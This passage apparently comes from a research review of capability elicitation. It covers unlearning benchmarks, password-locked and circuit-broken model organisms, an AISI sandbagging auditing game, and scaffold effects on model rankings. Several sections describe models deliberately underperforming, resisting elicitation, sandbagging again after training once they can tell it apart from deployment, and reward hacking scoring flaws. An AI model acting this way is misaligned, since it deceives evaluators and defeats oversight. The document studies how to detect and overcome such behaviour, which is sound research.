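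A low-dimensional matrix can still need more than one score, as a simplified case shows. Suppose that nine of the eleven methods always produce the same gain *x* on a given model, that the other two always produce the same gain *y*, and that *x* and *y* are unrelated across models. If *x* has a standard deviation of 4 points and *y* one of 12, the *x* component has a variance of 9 × 16 = 144 and the *y* component has a variance of 2 × 144 = 288. Two numbers per model reproduce all eleven columns exactly. But the first component, with 67 per cent of the variance, describes only the two methods that produce *y*, and a model's *x* does not help predict its *y*.

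A similar effect probably occurred in the real matrix. Che and colleagues describe centring the columns but not rescaling them, so methods whose gains vary more have more influence on the components. For the checkpoints in the table, prompting adds at most 14 points, while tampering adds up to 47. Analysing correlations would have put every method on the same scale and might have given a different first component.

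Che and colleagues also computed correlations, which suggest the same conclusion. Across the 65 models, the input methods correlate with one another at 0.78 to 0.97. The tampering methods correlate more variably, and generally more weakly, both with one another and with the input methods. When Che and colleagues grouped the methods by their correlations, methods that work alike tended to fall together, but some results were unexpected. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia behaved like the prompts that use no gradients. Fine-tuning on biology papers with LoRA and fine-tuning on them with all the weights were less similar to each other than the input methods were to the activation perturbations, although one would expect the two kinds of fine-tuning to be very similar. In these data, even fine-tuning therefore does not give a single score.

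### Predicting a result and bounding it

Perturbing activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia best predict the results of prompting, as their gains correlated with those from prompts. Fine-tuning on biology papers is more useful as an upper bound on those results. The better of the two methods that fine-tune on biology papers matched or beat the best of the five input methods on 64 of the 65 models.

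Che and colleagues ran a harder test with a private input method from AISI, which the researchers who ran the rest of the study could not see. Correlations were weaker, though deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia still predicted the results to some extent. Fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the private method on 60 of 65 models. The five exceptions mean that fine-tuning can't guarantee an upper limit on what prompts might extract, but a developer who wants a cautious estimate would still do better to fine-tune than to write more prompts.

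That advice may hold only for models with something suppressed. On the original Llama model, the best input method reached 75 per cent and the best tampering method 71. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment on refusals. Fine-tuning beat the best input method on eight of nine models, and the exception was a model that its makers had trained to comply with every request. Most dangerous-capability evaluations test models from which nobody has tried to remove the knowledge, and the evidence for the ceiling is much weaker for those models.

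Tampering results can also help forecast a model's highest gain under any input method. Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predict this gain from the model's gains under a few chosen methods, and they tested the forecasts by holding out all the models from one removal method at a time. With four predictors, allowing tampering methods among them raised the correlation between forecast and result from 0.77 to 0.83. Part of the improvement may come from selection, because the best set of predictors from a longer list cannot do worse than the best set from a shorter list it contains. Tampering results did not consistently improve forecasts of the average gain across input methods, as one would expect if the input methods already closely resemble one another.

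Changing the test weakened the predictions further. Scores on WMDP-Bio correlated at 0.64 with scores on a separate AISI test of biological capabilities. After Che and colleagues subtracted what WMDP-Bio predicted from the AISI scores, most tampering results had little relation to the remainder.

### How far the result carries

All 65 models come from one base model and eight training recipes. Related checkpoints inflate the correlations between methods because the early ones have lost little and so have little to regain under any method. The weighting reduces this inflation, because those early checkpoints also have low unlearning scores and so count for less. Che and colleagues caution that the points are not independent and do not treat their *p*-values as formal tests.

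The experiment on refusals is a weak replication. It used nine variants of the same Llama model, all published by others, and measured compliance with harmful requests instead of knowledge. Three components explained 96 per cent of the variation. Centred data from nine models have at most eight components, so the top three must explain at least 37.5 per cent even if the methods have nothing in common. Every method loaded positively on the first component, so these results fit a general susceptibility to elicitation better than the biology results do. But the nine models gave no clear evidence that gains from tampering correlate with gains from prompting. The choice of compliance measure also matters. *TamperBench* (2026), a collection of tests for tampered models, reports that increases on the measure Che and colleagues used correlate at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three similar measures.

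Che and colleagues' prompts may also have been weak. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier work by Łucki and colleagues on a different base model, Zephyr-7B, from which RMU had removed the same biology knowledge. The removal had lowered its accuracy from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent. An optimised prompt raised it to nearly 55 per cent, and fine-tuning on five examples from outside the removed material raised it to 62.4. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), cancelling certain directions in the activations raised it to 64.7. Three very different kinds of elicitation therefore gave results within about ten points of one another on that model. Che and colleagues' best prompt raised their RMU model only to 34 per cent. The base models and training runs differ, but some of the gap between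 prompting and tampering in their table could reflect a poor search for prompts.

Evidence from other base models is harder to interpret. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) used five methods to try to remove knowledge of harmless subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare) from two Llama models and one Qwen model. They then tried to recover it with worked examples in the prompt, optimised prompts and steering. Optimised prompts recovered nothing from Llama-3-8B after any of the removal methods, but did recover knowledge from other models. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the removed text, was the only removal method that consistently kept the results of steering near chance on all three models.

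Peleg and colleagues also measured how widely a model's internal representations of a subject scatter. Over 44 or 45 runs, more scatter went with less recovery from worked examples (a rank correlation of −0.51) but more recovery from optimised prompts (0.45) and steering (0.48). If this reversal is real, no single quantity could govern recovery under all three methods. However, the correlations use different measures of scatter for different methods, and another of the paper's scatter measures correlated negatively with recovery from steering (−0.45) in a comparison that used all 54 planned combinations. Recovery from worked examples was also close to zero throughout, so there was little variation to explain.

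### Did the method recover the knowledge or supply it?

A higher score after elicitation is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the method did not add that knowledge itself. Feng and colleagues argue that common methods do not meet this condition. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before the questions existed, so it could not have already learned about these authors. Fine-tuning still raised its accuracy on questions about other invented authors who did not appear in the fine-tuning data. Since facts about one invented author cannot be inferred from facts about another, the model must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written.

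Their case against optimised prompts starts with the possibility that the prompt itself contains the answers. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, and storing the answers to 55 per cent of 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430. This argument is weak on its own, because the search that produced such strings used fewer than ten questions and had no access to the answers to the others.

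To support this, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test until it had memorised the answers. They then optimised a string against that model using seven questions and gave the string to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. The string may have carried answers from the trained model to the original, but it may equally have pushed the original towards a shortcut or brought out knowledge it already had.

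Models may well be using shortcuts on this test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio. A model that knew no biology but followed this rule would outscore all eight unlearned models in the table, even under their best input method.

Results also depend on how the model's answer is read. On WMDP-Bio, Feng and colleagues' optimised prompt scored 53.9 per cent when they took the letter the model rated most probable, and 26.3 per cent when the model had to write out the answer. Fine-tuning restored performance when they scored letters but not when they scored the text of the answers, especially after a removal method called NPO. They also looked for the shortest added text that would make a model answer correctly. When the models had to write their answers, RMU made this harder than it was on the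 original model, while NPO tended to make it easier. When the models chose between letters, both methods made it slightly harder. A score matrix with one column per elicitation method would hide these differences, because each column assumes an answer format.

Che and colleagues' fine-tuning runs offer a fairly good check on whether higher scores reflect surviving knowledge or shortcuts for answering multiple-choice questions. In one of them, a single training step on harmless biology papers raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight removal methods. One step on such papers can hardly teach a model hazardous biology, and the papers contain no multiple-choice questions from which to learn a shortcut, so the knowledge was very probably still there. Shortcuts are a greater concern for the prompts and the activation perturbations, because Che and colleagues optimised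 them on 64 questions from WMDP-Bio itself. Correcting for any shortcuts would lower the prompting scores and make the two families of methods disagree even more.

### Knowledge that was never learned

Filtering the training data makes the distinction clearer. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. For comparison, they applied circuit-breaking (also called representation rerouting) to a model trained on the unfiltered text.

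Filtering and circuit-breaking fail under different methods. Filtered models stayed well below the unfiltered model through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the removed subject. Circuit-breaking soon failed under fine-tuning, even on Wikipedia, which left the filtered models' scores unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appear in the abstracts of biology papers, and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models answered well, while models with circuit-breaking still failed. The circuit-broken model therefore scores higher than the filtered one after fine-tuning, but lower when the abstract is supplied. No model, even with both safeguards, withstood both methods together.

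If the question is what the weights contain, supplying an abstract arguably tests reading rather than knowledge of biology. The difference matters less for an attacker with a search tool, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a person could read the abstract without the model's help. Results also differ between methods that supply no answers. Filtering held up better on average than circuit-breaking against optimised prompts, but it held up worse against prompts with 16 worked questions. Perturbing the activations of filtered models was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbation taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice questions.

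Whether a filtered model counts as incapable depends on the attacker's budget. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filtering would cost less than 100 dollars in computing if the attacker already has suitable data. The need for data may matter more than the computing cost, since O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make.

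Maiwald and colleagues tested models that predict protein sequences, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data lowered performance on viral proteins and hardly affected the rest. Fine-tuning on the missing families restored it for at most about $80, though the cost rose with model size. This fine-tuning clearly taught the models something new, since they had never seen those sequences. An evaluator can only roughly distinguish such teaching from eliciting knowledge a model already has, by how much training the recovery takes. Most of Che and colleagues' models needed a single step, while the filtered models needed thousands.

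Even that measure depends on what the evaluator tests. In *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to keep models from learning medicine, a filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. When training also actively suppressed the subject, the model needed 2.09 million, still far below the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The studies differ in their criterion as well as their models, because predicting the next word of a medical article is a different task from answering a question about it.

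*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that the two kinds of measure gave different results for Evo 2, a genome model deliberately trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. A simple classifier trained on 37 examples of the model's activations could still predict the virulence of influenza strains, and did so 77 per cent better than with activations from a general language model. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on influenza sequences made it much better at predicting such sequences within 100 steps, but raised the best correlation with virulence by only 5 per cent.

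## Do methods agree on a capability that a model withholds?

Che and colleagues could not know how much knowledge unlearning had left in their models, so a low score could mean that the knowledge was gone or that the elicitation method had missed it. Model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known property, remove most of this doubt. For example, researchers can train a model to show a capability only when its input contains a particular trigger. They measure the capability with the trigger, then test how much of it each elicitation method recovers without the trigger. If a method recovers little, it has missed a capability that the model has. These organisms stand in for models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform on an evaluation.

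### Models locked with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about seven billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They define a model as possessing a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it show that capability. A reasonable prompt cannot supply the capability itself. For example, it can ask a model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. The password counts as reasonable because it doesn't help with the task.

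Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations unlocked these models with very little data. On coding and mathematics problems, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written solution is more informative than a single answer letter and harder to memorise.

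The quality of the demonstrations also limited the result. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than the weaker model but worse than it was with the password, however many demonstrations it was trained on. An evaluator who fine-tunes a new model on an older model's answers could therefore underestimate the new model.

Reinforcement learning requires a way to judge answers but no demonstrations. It strengthens whatever the model gets right, so the locked model has to succeed occasionally. It recovered most of the hidden performance in code generation but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never found a correct solution. The score after reinforcement learning therefore depended on both what the model could do and how it behaved while locked. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) later showed that some model organisms can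 resist elicitation by reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on unrelated ones.

### The best method varies with the lock

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) applied circuit-breaking to a password-locked model to create a model organism that is more resistant to elicitation. Circuit-breaking trains the model's internal representations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability from both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models, but steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. A circuit-broken model tested only by prompting would therefore look capable on multiple-choice questions and incapable on code generation.

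*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods on these two kinds of organism and introduced another, which acts on attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information between positions in the text. When models were instructed to underperform, the activity of heads that normally vary together became less closely related. In Mistral-24B, switching off the heads that changed most raised accuracy on MMLU from 24 to 53 per cent, while switching off random heads gave 22 per cent. A stronger version of the method learns small adjustments to the selected heads from a few demonstrations.

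The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four model organisms made from two Mistral models. A prefill supplies the first words of the model's answer.

| Organism | Prefill | Five worked examples | Noise in the weights | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Fine-tuning (all weights) | Head adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.0 | 57.8 | 15.6 | 39.2 | 28.2 | 52.3 |
| Password-locked, instruct | 50.3 | 51.4 | 15.5 | 21.5 | 17.8 | 51.6 |
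| Circuit-broken, base | 60.8 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 25.4 | 28.1 | 0.1 | 34.0 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

Both password-locked models score higher than both circuit-broken ones with worked examples, but lower after fine-tuning all the weights. Spearman's rank correlation between those two columns is −0.8, but with only four models, a third of all possible orders would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative. The fine-tuning scores also varied by 10 points or more between runs for two of the four models. The disagreement within the third row is much clearer. That model scores 61 per cent when the answer is prefilled and 27 per cent with worked examples. Both methods change only the input, so even prompting does not give a single score for this model.

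Fine-tuning does surprisingly badly on the password-locked models, given how easily Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked theirs. A likely reason is that the questions were multiple-choice and there were few demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main comparison, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for MMLU.

That main comparison used ordinary models prompted to underperform. The next table gives their accuracy on the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge.

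| Model | No elicitation | Five worked examples | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Head adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.8 | 19.9 | 54.1 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3 | 63.8 | 48.3 | 63.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5 | 22.4 | 57.9 | 62.9 |

Qwen scores three times as high as Mistral with worked examples. The four models' scores span 44 points with that method but only 6 with the head adjustments, so most of the apparent difference in knowledge came from how well worked examples overcame the instruction. Qwen scores highest of the four with worked examples and lowest with LoRA, so an evaluator who used only one of these methods could rank it first or last.

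The head method compares the sandbagging condition with an honest one, which an evaluator facing an unknown model doesn't have. For the organisms, Niyigaba and colleagues used the prefilled model as a substitute, which works only if prefilling already recovers some of the capability. On the password-locked base model, giving five worked examples beat the head method and took almost no effort.

### An auditing game

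In these experiments the researchers knew which models were holding back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could identify such models without being told. A red team at AISI prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, coding, difficult science questions, noughts and crosses, and capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model uses software tools to find hidden text in a computer system.

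Two of the models were sandbaggers, made by training Llama-3.3-70B to imitate a Llama model about a ninth of its size. Cedar underperformed on nearly everything. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks, and its password was the number of spaces used to indent its tool descriptions. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team had made them look odd. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing.

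The blue team first had 160 person-hours in which it was not allowed to train the models. It mainly read transcripts and prompted the models, using worked examples and sixteen system prompts, among them Bible verses and instructions to do badly. The team expected sandbaggers to gain more than honest models. Cedar gained less than Yew, and different honest models responded to different prompts, so comparing each model with a trusted reference did not help. The team classified one of the five models correctly and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

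The blue team then had 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. For each test, they trained on a single correct solution by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. This recovered all of Cedar's hidden performance, and the team's stated confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 per cent. Training Oak on reasoning and coding solutions did not improve its capture-the-flag score, and the team ran out of time to train it on a capture-the-flag solution. They wrongly lowered their confidence that Oak was sandbagging from 93 to 49 per cent. They classified two of the five models correctly. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on one capture-the-flag solution raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

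Training on a demonstration of the test itself thus unlocked both sandbaggers, but other kinds of fine-tuning did not reliably do so. Training on a demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's capture-the-flag score by 17 points, but Oak, which underperformed selectively, showed almost no transfer between tests. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests raised neither sandbagger's performance, although earlier studies had unlocked models that way, often with training data closer to the test. Readers therefore learn little from a report that an evaluator "fine-tuned the model" unless they also know what the training data were.

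The method that elicited the sandbagging models' hidden capabilities also raised honest models' scores. One demonstration raised Baobab's score by 10 points on the science questions and the trusted reference model's by 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks. The blue team continued to suspect Baobab partly because of its gain. They had also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test, which tends to exaggerate improvement in every model.

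### Telling withholding from a weak method and from new learning

A model may score higher after fine-tuning than after prompting because it was withholding the capability, because the prompts were poor, or because the fine-tuning taught it something. The auditing game has a clear case of such learning, in which training on one winning game of noughts and crosses took most models to nearly 100 per cent. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the demonstrated moves. Testing the models against an opponent that varied its play would have shown whether they had become better at the game.

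Oak is harder to interpret. Its password raised its capture-the-flag score by 13 points and the demonstration raised it by about 35, so about 22 points of the demonstration's gain did not come from anything the password unlocked. The demonstration may have taught Oak to use the tools better, or brought out skill that the password left hidden. Cedar also scored higher after training than with its password. For both organisms, the score with the password is therefore a minimum for the true capability. Attributing Oak's whole gain to sandbagging would overestimate the sandbagging almost threefold.

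One way to separate elicitation from teaching is to measure how much information the model takes from the training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity for this. Let *loss*(*i*) be the model's loss on training example *i* just before it trains on that example, measured in bits as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. If *L* is the trained model's average loss on new examples, then over *n* examples

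*EDL* = Σ*loss*(*i*) − *n* · *L*.

Suppose a model starts by guessing among four options, which gives a loss of 2 bits per example, and ends at 0.5 bits after training on 1,000 examples. If the loss drops to 0.5 bits after the first example, the excess description length is 1.5 bits. If the loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, the excess description length is about 750 bits. The final model is equally good in both cases, but in the second the model took 500 times as much information from the data.

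A single example can be enough when the model already has the skill and needs only an indication of which skill to use. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses, and one example shows which kind of answer the test requires. *Bits That Count* reports that, in experiments on several model families, elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead measured the size of the change to the model, and found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

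A model that improves after absorbing a small amount of information did not necessarily have the capability already. The winning moves in noughts and crosses, for example, fit in one demonstration, so a model could learn them from scratch. Evaluators therefore have to compare the amount of information absorbed with the amount the test requires. Feng and colleagues raise a similar concern when they object that an optimised prompt could contain the answers. One demonstration cannot teach a thousand unrelated facts, so a large gain on a test of them points to existing knowledge or a shortcut. Answer format can also mislead, because a model quickly learns to write "The answer is X". Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, so that evaluators don't mistake this early improvement for knowledge.

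The kind of training doesn't settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it could not have produced, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent. A model can also have partial knowledge of something before it is trained on it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned models on the identifier codes of medical terms, and found that the speed of learning a term's code depended on how much latent knowledge of the pairing the model already had.

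An evaluator can check whether a method is weak by trying it on a model built to hide a known capability. If steering recovers nothing from that model, as in *The Elicitation Game*, then a low score from the same kind of steering on an unknown model is poor evidence that the unknown model is incapable. Success on the test model is less informative, because the unknown model may hide its capability in another way.

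Evidence that a model is withholding a capability has to come from its behaviour or its internal activity. One sign is a score far below chance. When instructed to underperform, Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.5 per cent on the school science questions used by Niyigaba and colleagues, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. A model that avoids the right answers this consistently must usually be able to identify them, unless it has stopped giving usable answers. But Cedar imitated a real, weaker model, so its score did not fall far below chance.

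Adding random noise to a model's weights is another check for sandbagging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* reports that honest models get predictably worse as the noise increases, while sandbagging models behave anomalously. In the auditing game, the effect was small. At the best noise level, accuracy averaged 1.09 times its original value on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where it was performing well. The difference can appear in an average over many tasks, but it is too small to show that a single model is sandbagging.

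Deception probes did better and correctly pointed to Cedar on many tests. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on their results.

A decision about safeguards may not depend on whether the model was withholding the capability or the prompts were poor. The capability exists in both cases, and the higher score is the better estimate. Even a capability learned during fine-tuning counts if an attacker could fine-tune the model on similar data. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the test's own tasks to remove any sandbagging, whether or not anyone can detect it. An evaluator would still want to know the cause, because a model that deliberately conceals its abilities is a safety problem in itself.

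### Why natural cases may be harder to unlock

All of these model organisms hide a capability because somebody trained or told them to, which may make it easier to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password lock can be a simple rule, while a model that hides a capability without being trained or told to may do so in ways that depend on the context. They also trained their models to do the task well before or during the locking, so good performance was probably unusually easy to elicit. Their weak model had also learned from the strong model's answers, which gave reinforcement learning some correct answers to build on.

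Researchers tested part of this worry with very small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that acquired it later through fine-tuning. They still needed only a small number, which is reassuring, but a model of 18 million parameters is a weak guide to how a frontier model would hide a capability.

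Supervision is another difficulty, because the auditing game used correct solutions from a stronger model, which may not exist for the most capable model of its time. In 2026, *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* examined this case on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Demonstrations combined with reinforcement learning reliably elicited the capability that the model organisms withheld, even under a weak supervisor. According to the summary published by MATS, a research training programme, neither method worked reliably alone. Reinforcement learning almost always led the model to exploit flaws in the scoring, and demonstrations fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. The combination failed when models could tell training from deployment, because they could do well in training and sandbag again afterwards. The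 Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* adds that the tasks were short and single-step, whereas a long research or programming project would give a model many more chances to introduce subtle errors.

A model that sandbags without being trained to might be easier to catch. Taylor and colleagues point out that the models they trained to sandbag had learned directly when to underperform and didn't need to reason about it. An untrained model might have to work out its strategy in text that an evaluator could read. Hardly any researchers have been able to compare the two, because, as Greenblatt and colleagues observe, there are only a few known natural cases in which elicitation failed.

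## Do scaffolds and computing budgets change which model scores highest?

Most evaluations test ordinary models, not sandbaggers or unlearned ones. The evaluator mainly chooses the scaffold and how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the model may use on each task. Better scaffolds and larger token budgets tend to raise scores, and the ranking may change if some models gain more than others.

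Suppose model A leads model B by *g* points, and changing the method adds *a* points to A's score and *b* to B's. The new lead is *g* + *a* − *b*. If *a* and *b* are equal, both scores shift by the same amount, and subtracting a constant would undo the change. If they differ, the method's effect depends on the model, which is called an interaction. The order reverses only when *b* − *a* exceeds *g*, so even a small interaction can reverse the ranking of two close models, while a large one can leave the ranking unchanged.

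### Four ways of asking the same questions

*Safety Under Scaffolding* tested six models, all current in February 2026, by asking each the same questions in four ways. The simplest was a direct call to the model. In a ReAct scaffold, the model could alternate between reasoning and using tools. In a multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first could then revise. In a map-reduce scaffold, the model split each question into parts, answered them separately and combined the results. The questions came from four benchmarks, which test for social bias, truthfulness, refusal of the right requests, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe.

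Across 60,112 scored answers, the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered the rate of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. The changes differed greatly between models, most clearly on sycophancy. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model resisted the user's opinion. It omits Gemini 3 Pro because the provider served a different version of Gemini for those questions.

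| Model | Direct call | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

The first three columns rank the models identically. Under map-reduce, Opus falls from first place to third. It had led GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points, but its score drops by 16.8 and GPT-5.2's rises by 3.3. GPT-5.2 therefore leads by 13.6. Opus's lead over Llama 4 shrinks even more, by 35.6 points, but Opus started 38 points ahead and still leads by 2.4. With about 500 questions per cell, each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points. GPT-5.2's lead over Opus is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the order of the four models below GPT-5.2 could easily be.

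Whether the leader changes with the scaffold depends on the test. Averaged over all four benchmarks, Opus ranks first of the five models under every scaffold, but its lead over the next model shrinks from 11.8 points with a direct call to 1.8 with map-reduce. Llama 4 rises from last place to second, and the rank correlation between the two rankings is only 0.3.

Some of this reordering comes from the way the scaffold handles multiple-choice questions. When the model splits a question into parts, the calls that answer the parts usually don't receive the answer options, which reappear only at the final step. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, restoring the options on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of the drop in score for four models, and none of it for Llama 4. Mistral, which had dropped from third place to fourth on these questions, returned to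 third. METR's rule of repairing spurious failures before the final test would therefore have removed part of the interaction between model and scaffold.

The study's generalizability coefficient of 0.251, mentioned earlier, is for an average over all scaffolds and benchmarks and is based on the five models with complete data. The estimated standard deviation between models is about 2.6 points, while a coefficient of 0.251 implies an error of about 4.5 points in each model's average. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8 per cent of the random variance, so the choice of benchmark affected the ranking more than the choice of scaffold.

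The coefficient's interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be useless for ranking the models or could rank them quite dependably. The estimate also depends on which data are included, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falling to 0 with the records that the study excluded as faulty. An interval this wide doesn't show whether the composite is reliable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* concludes that a single composite score is not a sound basis for deployment decisions, which is reasonable as a precaution.

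All four benchmarks measure safety behaviour. None tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or help to build a weapon, and scaffolds could have a much larger effect on those capabilities. For example, a model can do little to break into a computer without a command line. The ReAct scaffold in this study offered only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt, and the model used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs with detailed records.

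A smaller experiment also found that a scaffold's effect on behaviour depended on the model. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds. Raters who did not know which scaffold was in use scored 180 transcripts on how well the model's answers helped a user check those answers, for example by stating assumptions and uncertainties. A scaffold that explicitly asked for such help brought one model to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another. Each combination of model and scaffold had only about 15 transcripts, but a contrast that extreme is unlikely to be noise.

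### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

If stronger models needed less help from a scaffold, the problem would shrink as models improved. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested this on 139 questions for general-purpose assistants. The questions require a model to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps, so they are closer to capability tests than the safety benchmarks are, although the skills they test are harmless.

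Starace gave five models three attempts at each question in each of three scaffolds. One was a ReAct loop, one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one made the model write a complete plan before it could use any tools. Starace registered four predictions before collecting the data:

- For at least one model, the best scaffold would beat the worst by 10 points or more on the easier questions.
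- The three flagship models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5) would show smaller gaps than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
- The planner-actor-rater scaffold would beat ReAct on the harder questions but not on the easier ones.
- Planning first would help most on tasks that involve reading files.

The first prediction held, since Haiku had a gap of 23 points on the easier questions. The second failed at both levels in the full data. On the easier questions, the gaps for Opus (13 points), Gemini (6) and GPT-5.5 (4) were all smaller than Haiku's, but Sonnet's was smaller than that of Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 20 points for Haiku, 10 for Sonnet, 14 for Opus, 17 for Gemini and 6 for GPT-5.5. A software fault had also made some runs fail, mostly those of Anthropic's models in the two more elaborate scaffolds. Without the affected runs, the gap on the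 harder questions grew to 28 points for Opus, the largest of the five, and to 22 for Sonnet. On the easier questions, the gap for Opus shrank to 3 points, and the stronger of Anthropic's models did depend less on the scaffold. The third prediction held on the harder questions only for Anthropic's models, and the fourth was wrong.

Starace found a statistically significant interaction between scaffold and model in every version of the data. The interaction is large enough to reverse some rankings. On the harder questions, with the faulty runs removed, Opus got its lowest score in the ReAct scaffold and scored 28 points higher in its best one. GPT-5.5 could gain at most 6 points by switching from ReAct. So if GPT-5.5 led by less than 22 points in ReAct, Opus would overtake it when each model used its own best scaffold.

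These gaps likely overstate the scaffolds' effect. Each gap is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, so noise alone would produce one even if the scaffolds were equally good. If each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, that gap would average about 5 points. GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points may therefore be entirely noise. The ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of its disadvantage. Starace ran every model with its extended reasoning mode switched off, which may have made written plans more useful than they would otherwise be.

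According to Starace, a larger study by Ndzomga (2026) compared 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks, and found that scaffolds made absolute scores hard to predict but left the rank order stable. This is compatible with the previous result because a ranking can stay stable overall while models near the top change places, as in the earlier example of thirty models.

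### What more computing adds

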